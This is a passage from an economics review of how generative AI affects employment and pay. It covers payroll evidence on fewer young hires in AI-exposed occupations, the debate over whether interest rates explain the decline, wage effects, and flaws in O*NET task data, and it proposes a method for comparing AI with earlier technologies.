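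Every figure in the forecast is relative, so a prediction that electricians gain relative to accountants could be true whether both occupations grow or both shrink. The macroeconomists Adrien Auclert and David Romer suggested adding assumptions about labour supply so that the model could predict changes in total employment or demand. Papanikolaou answered that it would be hard to justify any particular set of assumptions.

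The model also leaves out new tasks, which could raise demand for any occupation that takes them on. It covers only income from work. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, found that industries whose technology improved became more productive while labour's share of their income fell. If a small group owns most of the AI capital, top incomes could grow faster than other incomes even as pay becomes more equal.

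### Young and old workers

An occupation can shrink without hurting anyone already in it if fewer young people enter. Liu and colleagues tested this by following age groups from one census to the next. The table shows how much less each group's employment in an occupation grew over ten years when mean exposure was one standard deviation higher.

| Group | Effect on employment growth |
|---|---|
| New entrants, aged 16–25 at the end of the decade | −9 points |
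| Aged 16–25 at the start | −2 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Aged 26–45 at the start | −7 points |
| Aged 46–65 at the start | −11 points |

Entry fell, and fewer older workers stayed. Like Kogan and colleagues, the researchers attribute this to skills tied to one generation of technology. Some of the loss may be early retirement, which census counts cannot distinguish from a move to another job. Concentrated exposure helped the youngest existing workers most, perhaps because they found it easier to change what they did.

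On this evidence, Liu and colleagues expect AI to hurt younger workers less than older ones, because the young can learn new skills more easily and have longer to benefit from them. This assumes that employers will still hire beginners who have learned the new skills, which is less certain when AI does the tasks that take under a year to learn.

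## What has happened so far to workers in AI-exposed occupations?

American data up to June 2026 show that AI-exposed occupations have kept growing overall and have added experienced workers, but they employ fewer people in their early twenties than they did in 2022. Liu and colleagues expected AI to hurt younger workers less than older ones, but these data suggest the opposite.

### Fewer young hires

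The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American employees. In the August 2026 update of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of ADP's clients, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by β, the task rating from Eloundou and colleagues.

Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Those two fifths therefore employed 19% fewer young workers than they would have if they had kept pace with the other three. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew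 by about 10%.

Firms did this by hiring fewer young people. Young workers left their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and the rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) also gives suggestive evidence that hiring of younger workers has slowed in exposed occupations.

When AT&T mechanised its telephone exchanges, the existing operators were worse off, but young women who reached working age later found other work. AI has so far not harmed most people already in exposed jobs, but it has made it harder for newcomers to get in. Some of those newcomers have probably found other work, because total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by only 2%. But payroll records count jobs, so they do not show what happened to graduates whom no exposed employer hired.

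*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, compares graduates by the AI exposure of their college major. Among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Computers had a similar effect on people without degrees, who moved from routine jobs into services.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's conversation data to separate tasks that people hand over to Claude from tasks they work through with it. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10% lower in occupations with one standard deviation more hand-over use. The difference shrank with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Joint use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with about 2% more growth among workers aged 41 to 49. Later conversation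 data gave much the same results.

These results fit the theory that demand for workers falls when technology substitutes for them and rises when it complements them. In Kogan and colleagues' data, though, labour-saving technology hurt workers of all ages about equally, so a loss confined to young workers is new. The conversation data are also an imperfect measure of which occupations use AI.

### How firm is the gap?

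The table shows how much less employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. It covers payroll clients that ADP's records include from 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Ages 22–25 | Ages 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −1 point |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −1 |
| Remote work | −15 | −3 |
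| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 | −3 |
| All three | −8 | −3 |

Neither the figures for older workers nor the −8 for the young are distinguishable from zero. Controlling for education halves the gap, but it is hard to say whether that control is appropriate. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are few occupations with similar education levels to compare. If AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the control removes part of AI's own effect. The smaller gap is the better estimate if something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduates' prospects.

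The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2 points, which is within the margin of error of zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The gap is similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. The sources differ for education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in the survey grew 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference. The evidence for a large loss of young people's jobs is therefore good for office industries but poor for the economy as a whole.

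### Interest rates or AI?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that rising interest rates explain young workers' difficulties better than AI does. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began its sharpest series of rate rises in forty years in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet are economists at Google, which sells AI.

In a sample of 238 million American job advertisements, those for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Almost half of the losses among the payroll study's two example groups, young software engineers and customer service workers, had already occurred by June 2023. Firms had hardly had time to replace anyone with AI by then. OpenAI did not sell a version of ChatGPT with privacy guarantees for companies until August 2023, and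 late that year fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI in the next six months to produce goods or services.

They also argue that a hiring freeze that treated all ages alike would look like a loss confined to the young. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hired and dismissed nobody for a year, it would end the year with no 22-year-olds, and its 22–25 group would have shrunk by a quarter. Each older group would stay the same size, because as many workers would age into it as out of it. Advertisements for junior and senior posts did fall roughly in parallel, and the decline in junior ones levelled off sooner.

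Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Allowing for rate sensitivity leaves the gap at 18 points (see table). However, the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

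The evidence against the ageing argument is stronger. People usually enter jobs that need a degree at 22 or later, so a hiring freeze shows up strongly around that age. But the payroll data show a similar gap among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that do not need a degree, where entry ages differ much less between exposed and unexposed work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that causes other than AI explain at least part of the early decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations. When they compare occupations within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of a firm's general troubles, the decline becomes notable only in 2024. Some of the decline also reversed a pandemic boom. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13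 points of that fall undid the boom, and the other 17 came after November 2022.

Other evidence on job advertisements favours the sceptics. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds little sign of a distinct AI-driven fall in demand. Sweden's central bank raised interest rates seven months before ChatGPT's release, and researchers writing in ProMarket used that gap to separate the effects of the two. They found little evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall in Swedish job advertisements. Iscenko and Curto Millet also cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that AI had no effect on individuals' earnings or hours. Job advertisements may be becoming a less reliable measure of demand, though, because AI makes it easy for employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

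Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, blames a market in which firms are hiring and firing few people, according to Fortune (2026). That would hurt anyone looking for a first job. That explanation accounts less well for why the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations kept widening into 2026, after interest rates had stabilised and then fallen. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably caused much of the decline before 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline, but nobody has isolated its effect.

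### Lower pay, same number of jobs

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, looked for an effect on pay in office-based industries such as finance, information and professional services. They used a government survey of pay from 2018 to 2025 and compared occupations within the same industry and year. A slump in the software industry, for instance, would not count as an effect of AI unless it hit exposed occupations harder. Their estimates give the percentage change in real hourly pay as

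100 · [exp(b · d) − 1],

where d is the difference in exposure between two occupations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and b was −0.083 in 2025. An occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure scores about 0.6 higher than one at the 10th, so its pay had fallen by 4.9% relative to the other. The figure for 2024 was 6.7%. Pay had shown no separate trend before 2022, and employment showed no detectable change.

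Webb finds that pay in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure to software fell 2% to 6% over thirty years relative to pay in those at the 25th. In Azar and colleagues' data, the same two percentiles of exposure to AI are about 0.24 apart, which implies a relative loss of 2% in three years. This estimate for AI already equals the low end of the range for software, but the comparison is rough because the two studies cover different industries, and the AI effect may not last.

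The 4.9% is also less exact than it looks, because it depends on a statistical reweighting that makes exposed and unexposed occupations more alike. The average loss over 2023 to 2025 is 4.6% with this reweighting, about 1.3% without it and about 6.8% with a different version.

Azar and colleagues then used Revelio, a database built from online career profiles and job advertisements. Between 2022 and 2026, starting pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure fell 10.8% relative to those at the 10th, and advertised pay fell 8.7%. The yearly rate at which workers in exposed jobs moved to other employers fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29% of its earlier level, while exits from work altogether did not rise. When rivals make fewer offers, an employer can hold pay down without losing staff. Consistent with this, workers' decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay after 2022,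 most of all in the most exposed occupations.

Industrial robots reduced both employment and pay in the places that adopted them. In exposed office jobs, pay seems to have changed before total employment. The payroll study conflicts with this, finding little difference in base pay by exposure and no obvious difference in the starting pay of young recruits. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter a good deal in well-paid jobs, and the payroll data cover all industries. Revelio also estimates much of its starting pay with a model, though it takes advertised pay directly from job advertisements. The payroll study's one sign of pressure on pay is that, among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs.

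Apollo's Edlich and Slok (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, based on records of what people use Claude for. Across 321 occupations, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in those with high use, again with no detectable effect on employment. They find the largest losses among low earners, including 24.3% for service workers, and none among top earners. The 24.3% loss seems too large for AI alone to have caused. Low-paid workers got unusually large pay rises after the pandemic, so a low-paid occupation that missed out on them would appear to have lost pay because of AI.

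### Is the mix of jobs changing faster than before?

If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share of workers in each occupation would be changing quickly. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, compare changes in the mix of occupations in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release with those when computers and the internet were spreading. The mix changed slightly faster after ChatGPT than in the two earlier periods, but the change had begun before ChatGPT. A 2026 Brookings review, *Research on AI and the labor market*, puts the pace of the past three years close to that after 1984, when computers were spreading commercially, and after 1996, when the internet was. It finds no acceleration since ChatGPT.

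Those earlier periods were fairly calm ones. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, sorted American workers since 1880 into about 20 groups of occupations and measured "churn" over each decade:

churn = Σ |a group's share of employment at the end − its share at the start|.

Both rises and falls in an occupation's share of employment add to churn. Between 2012 and 2022, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment, which adds 1.7 points, and business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4. Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 points and transport's fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways. The 1990s and the 2010s were among the decades with the least churn on record. Churn has risen since the pandemic, but according to the Brookings review, the shifts from 2019 to 2024 were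 still smaller than those of the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s.

Even if the mix of jobs is changing only as fast as it did in the early computer era, the effects could still be large, because computers went on changing that mix for decades. Deming and colleagues note that only half of American factory capacity ran on electricity in the early 1920s, some forty years after Edison's light bulb. The measure is also too coarse to detect what the payroll study found. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among the young workers in those occupations amounts to about 0.6% of all employment.

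Job polarisation had ended before ChatGPT appeared. Between 2016 and 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about 2 percentage points of employment share, while high-paid ones gained slightly more than 4. Science, technology and engineering jobs grew from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024. The employment share of office and administrative jobs fell by 22% between 2012 and 2022, after falling by 12% in the previous decade. Before generative AI, then, employment was already shifting towards educated work more clearly than it had in the computer era, and clerical jobs were declining fast. Further losses among clerks would be hard to tell apart from that trend.

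### Seniority or schooling?

Some economists now think that AI favours experience over education. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who used American CVs and job advertisements and found that entry into junior roles was falling, call this "seniority-biased technological change". The reasoning is that new graduates have mostly codified knowledge, learned from books and courses, which AI is good at, and that AI is worse at the tacit knowledge people gain through practice.

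Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated occupations on how much codified and tacit knowledge matter in them. Employment of young workers grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered more, but that link is no longer statistically significant once they control for the share of graduates. Employment of experienced workers grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more, and that link remains significant with the same control.

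Azar and colleagues could separate the effects of age and seniority because many older people hold junior posts. By 2026, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure was associated with a fall in starting pay of 7.5% for junior positions, 3.2% for mid-level ones and 1.8% for senior ones, the last of which was indistinguishable from zero. Starting pay for junior positions fell at every age, and the largest estimated fall was for people over 40. A 50-year-old claims clerk may therefore face a larger fall in starting pay than a 28-year-old team leader.

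This partly reconciles the new evidence with the old. In the earlier waves of automation that Liu, Kogan and their colleagues studied, older workers already in exposed jobs tended to lose most. Those losses built up over five or ten years, and the data on generative AI cover less than four. Employers find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss someone, so young workers could feel the effect first even if older workers lose more in the end. Older workers in exposed jobs have already been affected to some extent, since they too change employers less often than before.

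Schooling still matters as well as seniority. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the payroll study finds a gap between more and less exposed jobs for workers up to the age of 30, so experience seems to protect people less if they did not go to college. Advertisements for junior and senior posts have also fallen in parallel, which suggests that seniority alone does not explain the pattern.

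Azar and colleagues suggest that AI may be starting to reverse skill-biased technological change, but their data can't establish this because the study compares occupations within office industries and doesn't measure what graduates earn relative to everyone else. If junior graduates lose and senior graduates gain, the college premium could stay the same while its benefits shift to older people. In the 1980s, by contrast, the premium rose much more for young workers than for older ones.

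An advantage for senior workers may also not last, since junior workers later move into senior jobs. A financial analyst, for example, learns skills that a financial manager needs. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur 2026) models such career paths with data from LinkedIn profiles. In the model, automating one occupation can lead firms to automate more of the work further up the same path, presumably because fewer people are learning to do it. Young workers respond by starting in other occupations, which limits the effect on relative pay.

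## What measurement of task content would settle the comparison?

To work out which occupations a technology affects, researchers need to know what people in them do, which for the United States they usually look up in O\*NET or, for earlier decades, the DOT. The government compiles O\*NET for job seekers, careers advisers and training agencies, who need a good description of each job today. Comparing AI with computers or robots also requires good descriptions of the same jobs decades ago, and the official sources are much weaker for that period.

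### How officials describe occupations

The DOT's compilers published a fourth edition in 1977 and revised it in 1991, but they did not revisit every occupation each time. The occupations they skipped kept their old descriptions and so appeared not to have changed. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, compared the DOT with job advertisements. They concluded that its ratings capture the differences between occupations at one date but miss much of how occupations changed. Autor, Levy and Murnane therefore probably underestimated the fall in routine cognitive work within occupations.

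According to O\*NET (2024), O\*NET, which replaced the DOT, randomly samples businesses and then workers within them. Each worker fills in one of three questionnaires, on the job's knowledge, activities or conditions, and goes through a short list of the occupation's tasks. Trained analysts rate skills and abilities, which are more abstract, so the ability-based AI score by Felten and colleagues rests on analysts' judgement. Where workers are hard to find, O\*NET asks experts such as supervisors and trainers. Experts had covered about a quarter of occupations by 2024, and O\*NET expected them to cover up to 40% by early 2027 because fewer businesses and workers were responding. Some apparent changes in a job may therefore come from the switch from workers to experts.

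O\*NET updates its occupations slowly. The schedule in its *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* lists 2,639 updates of 895 occupations between April 2003 and August 2025, or about three each in 22 years. At 100 occupations a year, one full round takes nine years, so each release mixes descriptions of very different ages. Even the August 2026 release, which was unusually large, had new task ratings for only 205 occupations. If an occupation has identical ratings in two releases five years apart, it may be only because nobody surveyed it in between.

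O\*NET also keeps changing its questions and categories:

- In 2021 its staff rewrote many of the examples that tell people what a given point on a rating scale means, according to O\*NET's *Supporting Statement Part A* (2021). They revised how the examples appear again in 2024.
- Release 25.1 moved to a new classification of occupations, and O\*NET filled in 53 of them by combining data from older ones.
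- In February 2026 the number of "Job Zones", which group occupations by the preparation they need, fell from five to four. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports new assignments for 325 occupations.

These revisions may well improve O\*NET, but they make trends hard to read. For example, Eloundou and colleagues reported how exposure rises across the five old zones, and repeating that analysis on the newest release requires converting the zones first.

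AI now supplies some of the content too. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that AI and human experts together identified new tasks involving drones for 55 occupations. These tasks are a small part of the database, but if language models came to write many of the task lists, a rating of how exposed those lists are to language models would no longer be independent of the models.

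### Worker surveys and old job advertisements

The German survey that Spitz-Oener used to compare pencils and computers asked workers directly about their activities as well as their tools, in four waves from the late 1970s to the late 1990s. Researchers can use it to see whether bookkeepers' work changed, and whether it changed more for those who had a computer. Atalay and colleagues say no existing American survey allows the same analysis for that period.

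They instead took the text of job advertisements from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*, and matched 7.8 million of them to occupations. They counted words that indicate each kind of task, such as "analyze" for non-routine analytic work and "bookkeeping" for routine cognitive work. A program that finds words used in similar contexts added synonyms and scanner misreadings, such as "adverhslng" for "advertising".

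| Type of task | Mentions per 1,000 words, 1950 | Mentions per 1,000 words, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Non-routine interactive | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Routine cognitive | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Routine manual | 1.0 | 0.1 |

This is the familiar shift away from routine work, and the more important finding is where it took place. Let s_jt be occupation j's share of workers in year t, and T_jt the number of task words per 1,000 in its advertisements. The change in the average since 1950 is then

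Σ_j s_j,1950 · (T_jt − T_j,1950) + Σ_j (s_jt − s_j,1950) · T_jt.

The first sum is change within occupations, and the second comes from people moving between them. Suppose that in 1950 half of all workers are clerks, whose job advertisements contain 1 analytic word per 1,000, and half are managers, whose advertisements contain 5. By 2000, clerks are 40% of workers and their advertisements contain 3 such words, while managers are 60% and theirs contain 7. The average has risen from 3 to 5.4. Change within the two occupations accounts for 2 of those 2.4 points, and movement between them for 0.4. A study that kept the 1950 scores would find only the 0.4, a sixth of the change.

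In the data, 88% of the change in tasks took place within job titles. Most exposure research misses change within job titles because it fixes each occupation's tasks at one date.

The newspapers carry too few advertisements for construction, production and transport jobs, which are the ones that matter for robots. The matching to occupations is also rough. On a set of online advertisements that already had occupation codes, the method picked the same detailed code 36% of the time and the same broader code 53% of the time. Design engineers rank among the five most routine-manual job titles, presumably because the word list for that category includes "equipment" and "control". Employers may also have come to describe the same work in grander terms, which would inflate the 88%. Finally, word counts don't measure how many hours a task takes.

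### What a fair comparison needs

The census changes its list of occupations almost every decade, so researchers must convert codes between lists to compare occupations over time. The census archive IPUMS recodes other years into the 1950 list, and the *Data Appendix* to Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) describes a conversion of 1880 to 2022 into broad modern groups. Covering a longer period leaves less detail. Autor, Chin and their co-authors judged that no single set of occupations could cover 1940 to 2018 without losing too much detail, so they used 166 occupations for 1940–1980 and 306 for 1980–2018.

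Even recent scores need conversion. Yu had to convert the ability-based AI score from the 2010 classification to the 2018 one, and gave the specialties within an occupation equal weight when averaging them because nobody publishes how many people work in each.

The DOT provides task lists from the period for the years since 1939, though some entries were already old when they appeared. For earlier years, researchers mostly have to do without lists or use ones reconstructed by a language model, which may reflect hindsight. The exception is the 1899 report *Hand and Machine Labor*, which has nearly everything needed to compare technologies but covers only production work.

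Counting tasks without weighting them by time treats a five-minute task and a five-hour task alike, which can reverse a ranking of occupations by exposure. A professional might have six tasks, two of them exposed to AI and each of those taking 10% of the working week. A clerk might have four tasks, with the only exposed one taking 80% of the week. The professional has the larger share of exposed tasks, 33% against 25%, but the clerk spends more of the week on exposed work, 80% against 20%.

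| | Exposed tasks | Exposure by number of tasks | Exposure by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 2 of 6 | 33% | 20% |
| Clerk | 1 of 4 | 25% | 80% |

By number of tasks, AI affects the professional more. By time, it affects the clerk four times as much.

It also makes sense to weight tasks by value instead of time. If clients pay the professional mainly for those two tasks, so that they make up 60% of the value of the work, exposure by value is 60%. Value is harder to observe, since an employer pays one wage for the whole job.

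Workers surveyed by O\*NET rate how important, relevant and frequent each task is, but these ratings don't measure how long it takes. A monthly report may take three days, while checking messages every hour may take ten minutes altogether. For AI this may matter little in practice, because Steele and Cruz note that Anthropic found its occupation scores insensitive to weighting by time. However, that finding covers only one set of scores, and Anthropic estimated the time weights.

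For the past, one could calculate limits on exposure instead. If we know only that each task in the table takes at least 5% of the week, the professional's exposure could be anywhere from 10% to 80% and the clerk's anywhere from 5% to 85%. These ranges are too wide to rank the two, so we would still need evidence on hours, perhaps from old time-and-motion studies.

Settling the comparison would require scoring every technology by the same rule. Patents provide one, but they record what inventors hoped to build. The alternative is to ask about every technology what Eloundou and colleagues asked about language models: could equipment on sale in a given year have halved the time this task took, with no loss of quality? Raters today know which jobs disappeared, which could bias their answers. Atack and colleagues reduced this danger by showing their rater only verbs, without the occupation, but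 raters then lose the context of the task. Scoring each task both ways would show how much that matters.

The rule also needs to set when each technology is scored. A score for AI in 2023 reflects early language models, whereas a score for computers based on patents up to 2010 reflects a mature technology. It would be fairer to score each technology at its start and to score older ones again after a few decades.

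Ideally, adoption of every technology would be measured with a worker survey like the one Bick and colleagues ran for AI. The share of workers doing each task was stable from one wave to the next, so asking about ten tasks per occupation seems to be enough. However, a worker survey misses work that technology has taken over completely. If chatbots take over the work of 80 out of 100 call handlers and the remaining 20 deal with difficult callers by hand, a survey of those 20 would find almost no AI use. Employers would have to report the work that was taken over.

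Tasks within an occupation change, so researchers have to measure the task content of the same occupations again every few years and keep the old answers. Otherwise they will treat a secretary in 1976 and a secretary in 2000 as doing the same job.

### Work that did not exist before

Some of the change within occupations consists of work that few or no people did before. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2023) detected such work using US Census Bureau records. People answering the census describe their job in their own words, and clerks assign each answer to an occupation using an index of some 35,000 job titles. When clerks keep meeting a title missing from the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in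 2010.

Autor, Chin and colleagues compared each edition of the index with the one before, by computer and then by hand, and discarded titles that merely reworded an old one. They left out "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already listed. A few people had usually been doing the work before its title appeared. Orville and Wilbur Wright told the 1900 census that they were bicycle merchants and the next one that they were aeroplane inventors, four decades before the index listed aeroplane designers.

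"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work appeared in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. Since 1980, it has appeared mainly in highly paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

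The 60% is probably too high. The public census files do not show individual titles, so the calculation, which follows an approach by the economist Jeffrey Lin, assumes that workers are spread evenly over the titles in an occupation:

employment in new titles = (new titles / all titles) × employment in the occupation.

The older method estimates the share of workers doing new work from the share of job titles that are new. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 are new, it counts 5% of the workers as doing new work, even if nearly all of them still have the old titles. The team later got access to what people had written on the forms. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 had a title introduced since 1970. The older method gives about one in three for the same workers. The two methods agree closely on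 which broad occupations most new work is in, and the direct count confirms the move towards professional and managerial jobs.

A task list from a single date cannot show how an occupation's work changed. If researchers use a list from the start of a period, they can measure only the tasks that technology took away, because the tasks it helped create are not on the list. A list from the end leaves out the tasks that machines took over, so the occupation looks unaffected.

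This could bias the comparison between AI and computers in particular. Autor, Chin and colleagues matched patents to each occupation's tasks to find technology that might replace its workers, and to its job titles to find technology that might improve what it produces. For tasks, they used the 1939 Dictionary of Occupational Titles up to 1980 and the 1977 edition afterwards. A patent on storing confidential information matched the tasks of billing clerks and the job titles of computer systems analysts, so a measure based only on tasks would link it to the clerks alone.

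Patents that matched an occupation's job titles were associated with new kinds of work and growing employment, while patents that matched its tasks were associated with shrinking employment and no new work. The two kinds of exposure are hard to separate because occupations with much of one usually have much of the other (the correlation was 0.74 between 1980 and 2018). A fair comparison of computers and AI would need to measure both.

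There is hardly any evidence yet on new work created by AI. The latest edition of the index that the team could use dates from 2018, so it is missing any occupations that language models have created. The Census Bureau also added very few titles in 1990 and 2010, apparently for administrative reasons, so a small number of new titles may not mean that little new work appeared.

### A test that could fail

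With such data, the claim that AI falls on different occupations from earlier automation would become testable. For each technology k, take the occupations and tasks just before it spread. Let h_jo be the share of working time that occupation o spends on task j, and let e_jk be 1 if the technology can halve the time for that task and 0 otherwise. The exposure of the occupation is

E_ok = Σ_j h_jo · e_jk.

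Some technologies reach much more work than others, so the next step is to divide E_ok by the average exposure of all workers. Call the result R_ok. Then rank occupations by pay from 0 to 1 and fit

R_ok = a_k + b_k · (pay rank of o) + error,

with each occupation counted in proportion to the people in it. A slope b_k of 1 means that the best-paid occupations are more exposed than the worst-paid ones by as much as the average worker's exposure. A negative slope means that the technology falls mostly on low-paid work. The same calculation with years of schooling in place of pay gives a second slope.

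A straight line would miss a technology that mainly affects the middle of the pay scale, as Webb finds for software. Its slope could be zero, the same as for a technology that affected everyone equally. The test therefore also needs the share of all exposure that falls on professional and technical jobs. With N_o for employment, it is

P_k = Σ_(o professional or technical) N_o · E_ok / Σ_(all o) N_o · E_ok.

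This share has to be divided by the same jobs' share of employment, because there are many more professionals now than in 1910. A ratio of 1 means that the two shares are equal. Suppose an economy has two of the clerks from the earlier example for every professional, so that professionals are 33% of workers. If exposure is measured by the number of tasks, professionals have 40% of all exposure and a ratio of 1.2. If it is measured by time, they have 11% and a ratio of 0.33. The choice of weights would reverse the answer, so researchers should choose them before they see the results. They should also report professional and technical jobs separately, since lawyers and dental hygienists, for example, differ a good deal in exposure.

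These figures would all be inexact because raters disagree, surveys reach only some workers, and converting occupation codes involves guesses. One way to show the uncertainty is to repeat the calculation a thousand times, each time redrawing the raters, the surveyed workers and the disputed conversions, and to report the range that contains 95% of the results. The comparison depends on the range for the difference between two technologies, such as AI's slope minus the computer's.

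Finding no clear difference would not show that the slopes are similar, because poor data always produces wide ranges. The researchers would have to say in advance how small a gap counts as similar. Half the distance between the slopes for computers and robots would be a reasonable choice, provided those two differ.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The whole range for AI's difference from an earlier technology lies inside the agreed gap, on pay, on schooling and on the professional and technical ratio | Counts for resemblance to that technology |
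| The whole range lies outside the gap, with AI further towards well-paid and educated workers and a ratio clearly above the earlier one | Counts against resemblance |
| The slopes are similar but the ratios are not | AI falls on different jobs at similar levels of pay, such as professionals instead of well-paid production workers |
| The ranges run across the edge of the gap | The data cannot tell |

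Each earlier technology needs its own comparison. AI could resemble computers and not robots, and an average of the two would describe neither.

The last step is to repeat everything with adoption, replacing e_jk with the share of the work on each task for which people or firms actually use the technology. If AI differs from computers in exposure but not in adoption, employers are for now using AI in much the same occupations where they once used computers, even if it could also help in others, such as law. A difference in adoption alone would suggest a cause other than technical capability, such as privacy rules or how freely people can choose their tools.

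Researchers could run part of this test soon. For AI, the O\*NET release of August 2022 provides task lists from just before ChatGPT, although some entries were years old, and Bick and colleagues have measured adoption. For computers, researchers can use the 1977 DOT and surveys of computer use at work from 1984 onwards. Both sets of data lack time weights. Robots are harder to test because the data on their use cover industries, not occupations, so that comparison would have to rely on measures of exposure.

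Collecting better data from now on would cost little by comparison. O\*NET already sends workers a list of their tasks, and its staff could add questions on how many hours each task takes and which tools workers use for it. In June 2026 the Department of Labor's *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* (2026) asked the public how to improve O\*NET, including its timeliness and detail. Comments closed in August. Even if the department adopts such questions, the first answers will describe jobs that AI has already begun to change.
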